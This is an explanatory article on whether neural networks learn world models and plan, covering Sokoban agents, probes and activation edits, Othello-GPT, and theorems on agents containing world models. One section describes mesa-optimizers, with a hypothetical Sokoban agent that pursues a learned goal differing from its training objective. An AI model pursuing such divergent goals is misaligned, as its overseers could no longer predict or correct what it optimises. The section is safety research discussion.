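# Whether learned world models represent objects, affordances and salient states, and whether networks plan with them

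## What counts as a world model and as planning

A world model, in artificial intelligence, is a representation of an environment's state inside a machine, with or without a way to predict how actions change that state. A cleaning robot that stores its own position on a floor plan has a world model without prediction. If the robot can also compute where it would stand after turning left and driving a metre, its world model includes prediction. Planning means choosing with the help of such predictions: the machine represents a sequence of future actions, works out where the sequence leads and acts on the result. A reactive policy skips all of this and goes straight from the present situation to an action, as a thermostat does. ("Policy" is the field's word for any rule that selects actions.)

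Before computers could use world models, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. According to Quanta Magazine, prominent deep learning researchers including Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio think world models are essential for building AI.

The terms "world model" and "planning" are hard to apply to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and engineers train it by changing the weights until its outputs score well. They don't write the steps between input and output, so when a network plays a game well, nobody can simply look up whether it represents the board or considers moves it doesn't make. Researchers have to infer this from its behaviour, its weights, or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

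### Objects, affordances and salient states in a box-pushing puzzle

Much of the evidence on planning comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with an 8×8 grid, four boxes and four targets. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks it, neither the box nor the agent moves. The agent can't pull boxes. A level ends when every box is on a target, or after roughly 115 to 120 steps. During training the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, gains 10 for finishing and loses 0.01 at every step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a step penalty of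 0.1 and gives its network a 10×10 image whose outer ring is always wall, which leaves the same 8×8 playing area.

Because the agent can't pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost, though this may not become visible until many moves later. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every Sokoban puzzle without the running time growing very rapidly with puzzle size.

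A position with one box is enough to fix the vocabulary. Here `#` is wall, `P` the player, `B` the box and `T` the target:

```
#########
#...#...#
#.B....T#
#P..#...#
#########
```

The box is an object because it is a part of the scene that persists, moves as a unit and remains the same thing when its position changes. The input doesn't mark the box as an object. Bush and colleagues' agent receives seven numbers for each square, one of them 1 and the rest 0, showing whether the square holds wall, floor, box, agent, target, or a box or agent on a target. After a push, the code for "box" disappears from one square and appears on the next. A network would have to learn that this is one box moving and not two unrelated changes.

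An affordance is an action that a given agent could carry out successfully on an object or in a state, whether or not it does so. In the position above, the player can walk round to any side of the box, so the box affords a push in all four directions. Affordances depend on the situation as much as on the object. After one push to the right, the box stands in front of the doorway and the player can no longer get behind it to push it left, although the box itself hasn't changed.

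Three of the four possible first pushes make the puzzle unsolvable. If the player pushes the box up, it lies against the top wall, and the player would have to stand inside that wall to push it back down. Pushing it down or left fails for the same reason. Only pushing it right keeps the puzzle solvable, because the box has to pass through the doorway in the middle row. "Box in the doorway" is a salient state (also called a bottleneck, landmark or subgoal), meaning a state, or a feature of a state, on which the success of many plans depends. Every solution to this puzzle includes it. A plan is a represented sequence of future actions, and the shortest one that solves this puzzle is "up, right, right, right, right, right".

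A network that makes these six moves might represent all four of these or none, because the rule "step level with the box and keep pushing it away from the nearest side wall" happens to produce the same moves.

### Three things that people call a world model

The term "world model" has become common, but researchers still don't agree on what it means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and even plain action policies among its uses. Most uses fall into one of three groups, and evidence for a world model in one sense is often not evidence for one in another.

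Today "world model" most often means a trained simulator, or explicit world model, which is a module that its designers trained to predict future states or observations. In Zhu's notation, a forward dynamics model gives the probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$ of the next state, given the present state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the environment $e$. Some predictors take no action as input and only continue a video. Others output images without any underlying state. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), by the company World Labs, calls these image models renderers and reserves "simulator" for models that output a geometrically or physically faithful state. A renderer's city can look flawless from a drone's height but become incoherent when one tries to drive through it. Engineers know where an explicit world model sits in the system because they put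 it there, but its predictions may still be wrong.

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, usually use "world model" differently, to mean a map-like representation that formed in the activations without anyone building a module for it. This is an implicit world model, and it may be static and unable to predict anything.

In the third use, a world model is information that an outsider can recover from what an agent does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues for this use by relating a world model, a goal and a policy. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and infers the goal. The paper's procedure takes the policy and the goal and extracts the world model. The procedure does not require looking inside the network, so it does not show how the network stores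 the information or whether any part of it resembles a map.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use tic-tac-toe to distinguish behaviour from representation. A program could predict every next board from a table of move sequences. Its predictions would be perfect, and an outsider could reconstruct the rules from them, yet calling the table a model of the game seems unhelpful. Li and colleagues also note that the trained simulators used in reinforcement learning don't necessarily contain a world model in their sense, because a network can predict frames without a simple representation of the scene that produced them.

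### When a representation counts

Li and colleagues turn the map-like sense into a test. Some world $W$ produces the input $X$ through an observation process $\alpha$, such as a camera, and the network turns $X$ into an output $Y$. Cut the network at an intermediate layer and call the activations there $Z$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, computes $Z$ from $X$; the second part, $f_2$, computes $Y$ from $Z$. Let $\varphi_1$ be a function that reduces the world to a simplified picture $M$. The activations contain the world model $M$ if there is a function $g$ such that, for every state $w$ of the world,

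$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

This means that applying $g$ to the activations gives the same simplified picture as simplifying the world directly. For a robot vacuum cleaner, $W$ is the living room with everything in it and $M$ is the robot's position on a floor plan.

Without a limit on $g$, the condition is trivial to meet, because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could do all the computation itself. The test therefore restricts $g$ to a class of simple functions fixed in advance, for instance linear functions, the value of a single neuron or a very small network. In practice $g$ is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a named property from activations. The simplification $\varphi_1$ must also be simple, or at least describable in terms a person can understand, though Li and colleagues admit that this second option is vague.

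Most importantly, a world model counts as *learned* only if no function from the same simple class as the probe can recover it from the raw input. In Sokoban, for example, Bush and colleagues' agent receives "there is a box on this square" as one of its input numbers, so a probe that finds it in the activations hasn't found anything the network had to compute. But whether the player can get to the far side of a box depends on the whole layout of walls and boxes, and no weighted sum of the input numbers gives it in general. A probe that could read this from the activations would have found something the network had computed.

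Inputs can also contain a map in less obvious ways. Counts of which words occur near each other already encode, in roughly linear form, relations such as that between a country and its capital, so a linear map of geography inside a language model may come partly from its text. A theorem by Floris Takens gives another example. If a system's state has $n$ dimensions, then under mild conditions a window of $2n+1$ successive measurements of a single quantity contains a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A network trained on such measurements can therefore look as if it had discovered the hidden system when the copy was already in its input.

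Li and colleagues add three more labels. A world model is *emergent* if a simple function can't compute it from the output either, so sentiment doesn't qualify in a network whose task is to classify sentiment. It is *causal* if it helps determine some aspect of the output, which researchers check with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A world model is *local* if it works only for some part of the world's states, and Li and colleagues suspect that we can hope for no more than this in general-purpose systems.

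The equations hold only approximately in real networks, so a positive result is a matter of degree. If a probe does much better than chance but still makes many errors, the network may be combining a partial map with rules of thumb.

The criteria cover only states, because Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could represent the position of every box and pass all of these tests without holding any information about what a push does. Its representation would lack affordances, and the network couldn't use it to evaluate a plan.

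### From reactive rules to search

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, used to define planning as consulting an explicit world model to pick actions with good long-term results. AlphaZero does this with the rules of the game and a hand-written search procedure, MuZero uses a learned model and a hand-written search, and a later system called Thinker learns both the model and the search. This definition excludes model-free agents, which train without an explicit world model, regardless of what they compute internally.

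Bush and colleagues define planning by its function. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. How it predicts doesn't matter. This definition is close to the view in classical AI, where planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and to one in neuroscience, where it means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Bush and colleagues count only planning at the moment of decision, which excludes using a world model during training to improve the policy ("background planning").

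Taufeeque and colleagues draw finer distinctions. They define a plan as just a sequence of future actions. A plan is *causally represented* if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model $m$ can read it from the network's present activations $z_t$, so that for a future state $s_k$ the prediction $m(z_t, s_k)$ usually matches the action $a_k$ that the agent will take there. Second, changing $z_t$ changes the agent's actions in the way that $m$ predicts. Search also requires forming several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value.

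The two definitions give different results for a case that may well be common. Suppose that a network facing the doorway puzzle first represents "push the box up", then represents that the box would get stuck against the wall, and changes the plan to "push it right". It never represents both plans at once or assigns either a value. This counts as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition but not as search under Taufeeque and colleagues'. Both groups studied networks of the same design, and some of the difference between their conclusions comes from how they define these terms.

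Put in order, the possibilities form a ladder:

| Rung | What happens when the agent chooses | In the doorway puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | The present input fixes the action | "If there is a box beside you, push it" |
| Reactive policy with a map | A rule runs on a learned representation of the state | "If the box is in line with the doorway, push it" |
| Causally represented plan | Activations encode future actions, and editing them changes behaviour | An experimenter can read and alter the coming pushes |
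| Evaluated plan | Predicted consequences decide whether a plan stands | "Push up" gives way because the box would stick |
| Search | Several candidate plans compete on predicted value | The agent compares "up", "left" and "right" and takes the best |

Deliberate choice begins at the fourth rung, where an agent selects an action because of predicted consequences that it evaluates at that moment. The third rung is easy to overrate. In a puzzle without chance, a fixed network's current state and the board together determine all its later moves, so its activations may encode a forecast of those moves even if it never evaluated an alternative. The forecast may even drive behaviour, as a memorised routine drives a dancer's steps.

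An agent's skill doesn't show whether it plans. Amortised planning, which means training a network to output directly the actions that planning would have found, can produce an agent that plays like a planner but only reacts. *No Plan, Yet Human* (2026) compares human performance on a clinical planning task with AICON, a robotics model with no lookahead. AICON fits the performance of groups with impaired planning most closely, especially patients with Parkinson's disease or stroke, but it also captures part of what healthy participants do. A fair share of success on a planning test can therefore come from reacting to whatever the task makes available at each step. The result doesn't show that human planning is an illusion, because AICON models one component of problem solving and omits the deliberate strategies that healthy people appear to use.

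### What depends on the answer

The rung a system is on matters for AI safety because it affects how the system fails. Taufeeque and colleagues connect their work to "mesa-optimizers", a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Such a system's goals may differ from its training objective. Suppose a Sokoban network were trained only on levels with targets along the right-hand wall. If it learned to plan towards "boxes at the right-hand wall", it would score perfectly in training, but on a level with targets elsewhere it would find its way round new obstacles to the wrong squares. A reactive network with the same flaw would also push boxes to the right, but would be much more likely to get stuck.

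In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that fully understanding an advanced AI's world model alone would be enough to align it with human intentions, without reading its plans or goals. Developers could locate a concept such as "what the user means" in the world model and retrain the AI to pursue it. Or they could keep only the world model and train, or write by hand, a new decision-maker on top. Ruthenis expects the world model to be the easiest part to read because every other part of the system must draw on it, so its contents need a consistent format, whereas values and rules of thumb can be stored in any ad hoc way. He grants that the evidence from present networks is mixed. When researchers edit a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it writes about the tower as if it stood there, but doesn't mention the tower when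 writing about Rome.

A commenter on the essay objected that it leaves out motivation, since two agents with the same concepts and different purposes behave differently. Ruthenis replied that he had never claimed otherwise, since having the concept of a paperclip doesn't make anyone want paperclips. He said his aim was to build a different agent on the interpreted model. That answers the objection for his approach, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what goals an existing network has. His later *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* moves further from existing networks and proposes producing an interpretable world model with no agent attached. He is cautiously optimistic that this can be done safely, though one difficulty he names is that the process that builds the model might itself acquire goals.

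## How probes and interventions work

Suppose a Sokoban agent has finished training and a researcher wants to know whether its activations contain the position of a box. The researcher lets the agent play several thousand levels and, at every time step, saves the activations of one layer as a vector $h$. The game program records the true position at each step, which supplies the labels, here the column $y$ in which the box stands. The researcher then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

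$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

as close as possible to $y$, usually with a small penalty on large weights. This is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no label, the same weighted sum passes through a function that turns it into a probability. Only $w$ and $b$ change during the fitting. The agent's own weights stay as they were.

Researchers have to score a probe on episodes (complete play-throughs of a level) that they didn't use to fit it. Holding out single time steps isn't enough, because consecutive positions are almost identical, so a probe could do well on step 41 by memorising step 40.

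For a quantity such as a position, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. Say the box stands in columns 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four held-out positions. The average is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 20. A probe that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 has squared errors adding up to 2, so its $R^2$ is 0.9. One that always predicts 5 scores 0. One that predicts 8, 6, 4 and 2 has squared errors of 80 and scores −3, which is why published tables sometimes contain negative values: the probe did worse than the average would have done.

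When a probe predicts categories, accuracy can be misleading if one class is rare. If the agent will push a box from 50 of 1,000 squares, a probe that always outputs "no push" is 95% accurate but useless. For the "push" class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's "push" outputs that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of real pushes that it finds. The F1 score of a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes. The useless probe gets 0.97 on "no push" and 0 on "push", so its macro F1 is 0.49.

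### The label decides what a probe tests

The same activations can serve for very different questions, because only the labels change. In the doorway puzzle from the previous section, the player has to push a box to the right through a gap in a wall. Three labels for that box come out as follows, assuming an agent that solves the puzzle:

| Label | What it tests | At the start | After one push to the right |
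|---|---|---|---|
| "A box is here" (on the box's current square) | State | Yes | Yes |
| "The box can be pushed left" | Affordance | Yes | No |
| "The agent will push it left" | Plan | No | No |

The game program can compute the affordance label by checking whether the square to the left is free and whether the player can walk to the square on the right. The researcher gets the plan label by looking further along in the same recorded episode to see what the agent did.

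A probe's success with one label doesn't show that the network also represents another. An agent never makes an impossible push, so "can push" and "will push" are both false in a large set of positions, and a probe trained on "will push" may score well by detecting "can push" instead. Testing that probe only on positions where the push is possible removes this shortcut.

### What the controls catch

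Fitting the same kind of probe to the raw input tests the "learned" criterion from the previous section by checking whether a label can already be read from the input. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this for networks that simulate Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on the pixels predicted the paddle's position with an $R^2$ of 0.9989, so finding that position inside the network doesn't show that the network learned it. For the ball's horizontal position, the pixel probe's $R^2$ was −1.31, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

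Probing a copy of the network with random weights shows how much a probe can recover just because some information survives almost any scrambling of the input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and fitted probes for whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, but a linear probe on an untrained copy was wrong only 27 to 29% of the time. An error of 25% on the trained network would therefore be much better than guessing "empty", but very little evidence that training had taught the network to represent the board.

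Training a probe on shuffled labels can reveal memorisation and leaks. If the probe can fit the shuffled labels, its score on the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the real ones. If it also beats chance on held-out data, test examples have leaked into the training data. Near-identical neighbouring time steps can also cause a leak when they are split between training and test data. Shuffling labels by time step misses this because it gives neighbours unrelated labels, but swapping labels between whole episodes reveals it.

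Researchers compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one (usually a small neural network) to check whether the probe is computing the information itself instead of reading it from the network. If the linear probe is nearly as accurate, the information was already in a simple form. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the network may store the information in a more complicated form or the nonlinear probe may have computed it.

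Even a well-controlled score has no fixed meaning across datasets, as Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out. Garg proposes measuring each score against a floor, the best $R^2$ that a declared set of simple inputs allows, and a ceiling, the best that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg tested this on a network trained to pool the results of several scientific studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. The probe recovered about the same share of the available information, so the drop in $R^2$ reflected less informative data rather than a decayed representation. When Garg applied similar floors to four well-known claims about language models, some held up, but the input text alone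 largely explained others.

### Editing activations

A probe can pass all of these controls and still find something that the network never uses, so testing for use takes an intervention. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a simple way this could happen, in which the activations fall into two blocks and the map is in one, but the rest of the network uses only the other. This is plausible, because Taufeeque and colleagues found Sokoban probes that predict well but barely affect the agent's moves when used for edits.

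The simplest intervention adds the probe's weights to the activations,

$$h' = h + w,$$

often after multiplying $w$ by some chosen strength. This raises the probe's output by the same amount whatever $h$ was. The push may therefore be too weak in one position, and in another it may change activations that already had the wanted value.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead compute the smallest edit that brings the output up to a target $\alpha$. Writing $p$ for the probe's weights,

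$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{|p|^2}.$$

The edit runs along $p$ because movement at right angles to $p$ makes the edit longer without changing the output. Take $h = (1, 2)$, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 5$. The present output is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, which is 2.8 short of the target, and $|p|^2 = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. So

$$h' = (1, 2) + 2.8\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.68, 4.24),$$

and the new output is $1.608 + 3.392 = 5$. The simple edit would have given $(1.6, 2.8)$ and an output of 3.2. If the output had already been above 5, the formula would have left $h$ alone. For a probe with several classes, such as the four directions and "no visit", Taufeeque and colleagues also set the outputs of the other classes to zero. The target still needs tuning: a low $\alpha$ may do nothing, and a high one can make the agent move at random.

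An edit needs to be compared with one of equal size in a random direction. Moving activations far enough from their normal range in any direction will change the network's output, so a change alone isn't evidence that the direction represents anything. In a layer with 512 numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to $p$ (typically only about 4% of its length lies along $p$), so a random edit moves the activations just as far but barely changes the probe's output. In the two-number example, moving 2.8 at right angles to $p$ gives $(3.24, 0.32)$, and the probe's output is still 2.2. If the agent pushes the box left after the probe edit but not after the random one, the size of the edit can't explain the effect, so its direction must be responsible.

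Zhang's interventions lack this comparison. Zhang moved a simulator's activations along the probe directions, and larger moves changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But larger moves in most directions would probably do the same. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the right place, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

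### Ablation and sparse autoencoders

Adding a direction shows that it *can* steer the network. Ablation tests whether the network depends on something by removing it and measuring how the network's behavior changes. Removing the component along $p$ from $h = (1, 2)$ gives $(-0.32, 0.24)$, for which the probe's output is zero. Researchers also ablate single neurons or whole blocks of input. They must choose what to replace the removed values with, because zero may be a value that never normally occurs there. Zhang tried zeros, averages and random entries, and found nearly the same order of importance for the parts of the image with all three. A small effect is ambiguous because another part of the network may hold the same information.

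Patching is a related method that replaces activations in one run with activations from another. The experimenter stores the activations from a clean run, spoils the input of a second run, and copies one stored activation into the second run. If $m$ is a score of the network's performance, the share of lost performance that the patch recovers is $(m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{spoiled}})/(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{spoiled}})$.

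All of this starts from labels that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the list by multiplying it with a matrix $W_d$. Training minimises

$$|x - W_d f|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second, with strength $\lambda$, rewards using few features. A researcher then looks at the situations in which each feature is active and tries to name it, which may turn up a property that nobody would have written a label for.

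How well this works depends a good deal on the autoencoder. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) built a detector for illegal Othello moves that uses only how much Othello-GPT's activations change from one move to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Using features from the best of eight kinds of autoencoder raised this to about 75%, though only some of the eight beat the plain activations. In a 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite, Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board with autoencoders.

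### Othello-GPT

Most of these methods, and most of the arguments about them, appear in the work on Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from where the disc was placed.

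Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "C5, D6". The network was trained only to predict the next move and received neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

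Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%. Nonlinear probes got as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the network. To test whether the network used this representation of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported one disc in a different colour. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so they changed the activations in small steps that each brought the probe's output closer to the target. They repeated this at every later layer because those layers still drew on unedited information and partly undid the change.

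Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and wrong moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the output changed, since a random edit is unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves for such a board.

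Because the probes were nonlinear, they may have computed the board themselves rather than read it from the network (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. On 1,000 held-out games, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75% with the black-and-white labels and 62% from guessing the most likely state of each square.

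A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. If the network stores "mine", a probe for "black" has to check whose turn it is and reverse the answer every other move, which no weighted sum can do. The nonlinear probes were plausibly adding little beyond this conversion. The earlier failure of the linear probes was therefore due more to the choice of labels than to the network.

Adding a linear direction once at each layer was enough to edit the model's representation of the board. Switching a disc's owner left 0.10 errors per position and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 of 97%. They used F1 because most squares are not flipped on a given move. Labels for flipped discs describe a change in the board, so they are closer to dynamics than a static map is.

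A move's legality is the nearest thing in Othello to an affordance. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square that traps nothing, and onto a square where only the opponent could have played. Finding legality is less surprising than finding the board state, because Othello-GPT learned to output legal moves. The distinction among illegal moves is more interesting because the training task didn't require it.

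In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid using trained probes. They trained seven language models on Othello and searched for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without using any matching pairs. They report up to 99% accuracy and consider this much stronger evidence for a learned board. The method avoids the pitfalls of probing, but models trained on the same games might also agree because they learned the same shortcuts. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models made more errors when producing two moves in a row, with error rates rising from under 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

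#### A bag of heuristics?

Finding a representation of the board in Othello-GPT doesn't explain how the network computes it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. This happened more often towards the end of the game, yet editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions. They guessed that several mechanisms run in parallel, and that a nearly full board allows simpler rules.

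In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues' best guess is that the network works out the board by adding up many local rules, each usually but not always right, rather than by using a compact algorithm. Under one rule they traced, roughly, if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the mistake. They also counted 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal, and found single neurons in three layers that detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly.

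Removing pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 had a small effect in the expected direction. The probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average, while that of other moves hardly changed. In the last layer, removing them *raised* the probability of matching moves by 15%, so the pattern neurons there suppress those moves. Lin and colleagues call the work an interim report and say they can't rule out that the network also learned a single succinct algorithm.

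Readers of the post offered two replies. The first is that an algorithm can be hard to recognize when its steps run in parallel. A fast circuit for adding numbers also looks like a collection of small local checks when examined gate by gate. If a short description could generate the whole list of Othello rules, those rules would together be an algorithm carried out in parallel. The second reply is that the transformer's design limits how it can compute the board. The obvious method updates the board move by move, which takes up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also cannot look up the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only at a late layer, when the current one should be complete too. Making partly correct guesses and repairing them in later layers may be close to the best this design allows.

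The second reply seems strong, and it makes the objection less about Othello-GPT having learned badly than about what to expect from networks of fixed depth. The first reply depends on whether the short description exists, and nobody has produced it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits decision trees to individual neurons, but still describes the network as updating a board and then using it to predict moves. The dispute doesn't undermine the editing results, but it weakens any inference from the network representing a board to its following the rules everywhere. There is direct reason to doubt that inference for the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Its nonlinear probes had error rates of at least 9.4%, and Cao and colleagues cite a test by Vafa and colleagues in which it accepted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after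 another opening that led to the same board.

### Tools for networks that simulate

Software for this kind of research was developed around language models and doesn't support actions, environment steps or predicted futures, so researchers rewrite their probes and edits for every new simulator. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey et al., 2026) introduces a shared toolkit called WorldModelLens. Each model must provide four functions, which encode an observation into a latent state (the vector that summarises the model's situation), advance this state by a step, supply a starting state and draw a sample. A model can also declare optional capabilities, such as predicting rewards, choosing actions and generating images.

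An analysis written for these functions should run on any of the models. It can also replay a recorded episode with one activation changed and measure how the model's predicted future differs, which a language-model tool can't do. Challagundla and colleagues provide connections for several families of simulator, but have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions.

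## Theorems on whether capable agents must model the world

A theorem could cover every agent above some level of competence, whatever its design, whereas probes and interventions test one network at a time. In 1970 the control theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by continuously sensing and acting, without an internal description of its surroundings.

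Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than their paper's title claims. According to *General agents contain world models*, it establishes, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action rather than a random one. Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model. But the regulator may take the same action in every state. For example, if the best way to keep a greenhouse warm is to leave the heater on in all weather, then a heater that is always on is a good regulator and, by this reasoning, a model of the weather. The theorem inspired Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, but they think the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings and don't see an immediate use for it with neural networks.

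### What the agent has to be able to do

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, starts from the agent's competence instead. Its theorem assumes an environment with at least two actions and finitely many states, which the agent fully observes. The probabilities that govern what each action does must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. Sokoban violates this last condition because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so the theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban agents that supply much of the evidence on planning.

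A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also chain simple goals that the agent must complete in order, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the chain. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

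The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the goal and the history so far as input. Its competence has two parameters, a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed 90% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

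### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot stands at the foot of a wet ramp. When it drives forward, it reaches the top with probability $p = 0.8$ and otherwise slides back. An outsider wants to find $p$ but can only set goals and watch the robot's first action.

The outsider offers a choice between two goals that exclude each other. The robot can turn left now and then, in five attempts at the ramp, reach the top *at most* $k$ times. Or it can turn right now and reach the top *more than* $k$ times. The turn has no effect on the ramp and only commits the robot to one alternative. Between attempts the robot may take as long as it likes to get back to the foot, so all that matters is which count of successes is more likely. The binomial distribution gives the odds:

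| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | Right |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Right |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | Right |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | Right |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at $k = 4$, the median number of successes. Dividing this by the number of attempts gives the estimate $4/5 = 0.8$. The estimate is exactly right by chance, since any $p$ between about 0.69 and 0.87 produces a switch at the same place. A robot with $\delta = 0.2$ must also switch at 4, because in every row the worse alternative is less than 80% as likely as the better one. A robot with $\delta = 0.6$ could still turn right at $k = 4$, and the estimate would then be 1.

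More attempts make the estimate finer. Each attempt adds two links to the chain (get to the foot and drive, then arrive or fail to arrive) and the opening turn adds one, so $N$ attempts need a goal of depth $n = 2N+1$. The theorem guarantees that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the ramp with $\delta = 0.2$, five attempts mean a depth of 11 and a bound of $\sqrt{0.32/(10 \times 0.8)} = 0.2$, so the outsider learns only that $p$ lies within 0.2 of the estimate. With 500 attempts, the depth is 1,001 and the bound is $\sqrt{0.32/(1000 \times 0.8)} = 0.02$. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only 2% as often as the best policy still gives a bound of 0.02 if it maintains that ratio up to a depth of 40,001.

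Rare transitions are harder to recover accurately. If the robot had a 1% chance of reaching the top, the error bound would be about 0.005 at depth 1,001, or half the probability, and about 0.05 at depth 11, or five times the probability. An agent with limited competence can therefore lack an accurate model of unlikely transitions. Transitions that always or never happen can be recovered exactly.

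Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function, which is a predictive world model.

### Agents with immediate goals

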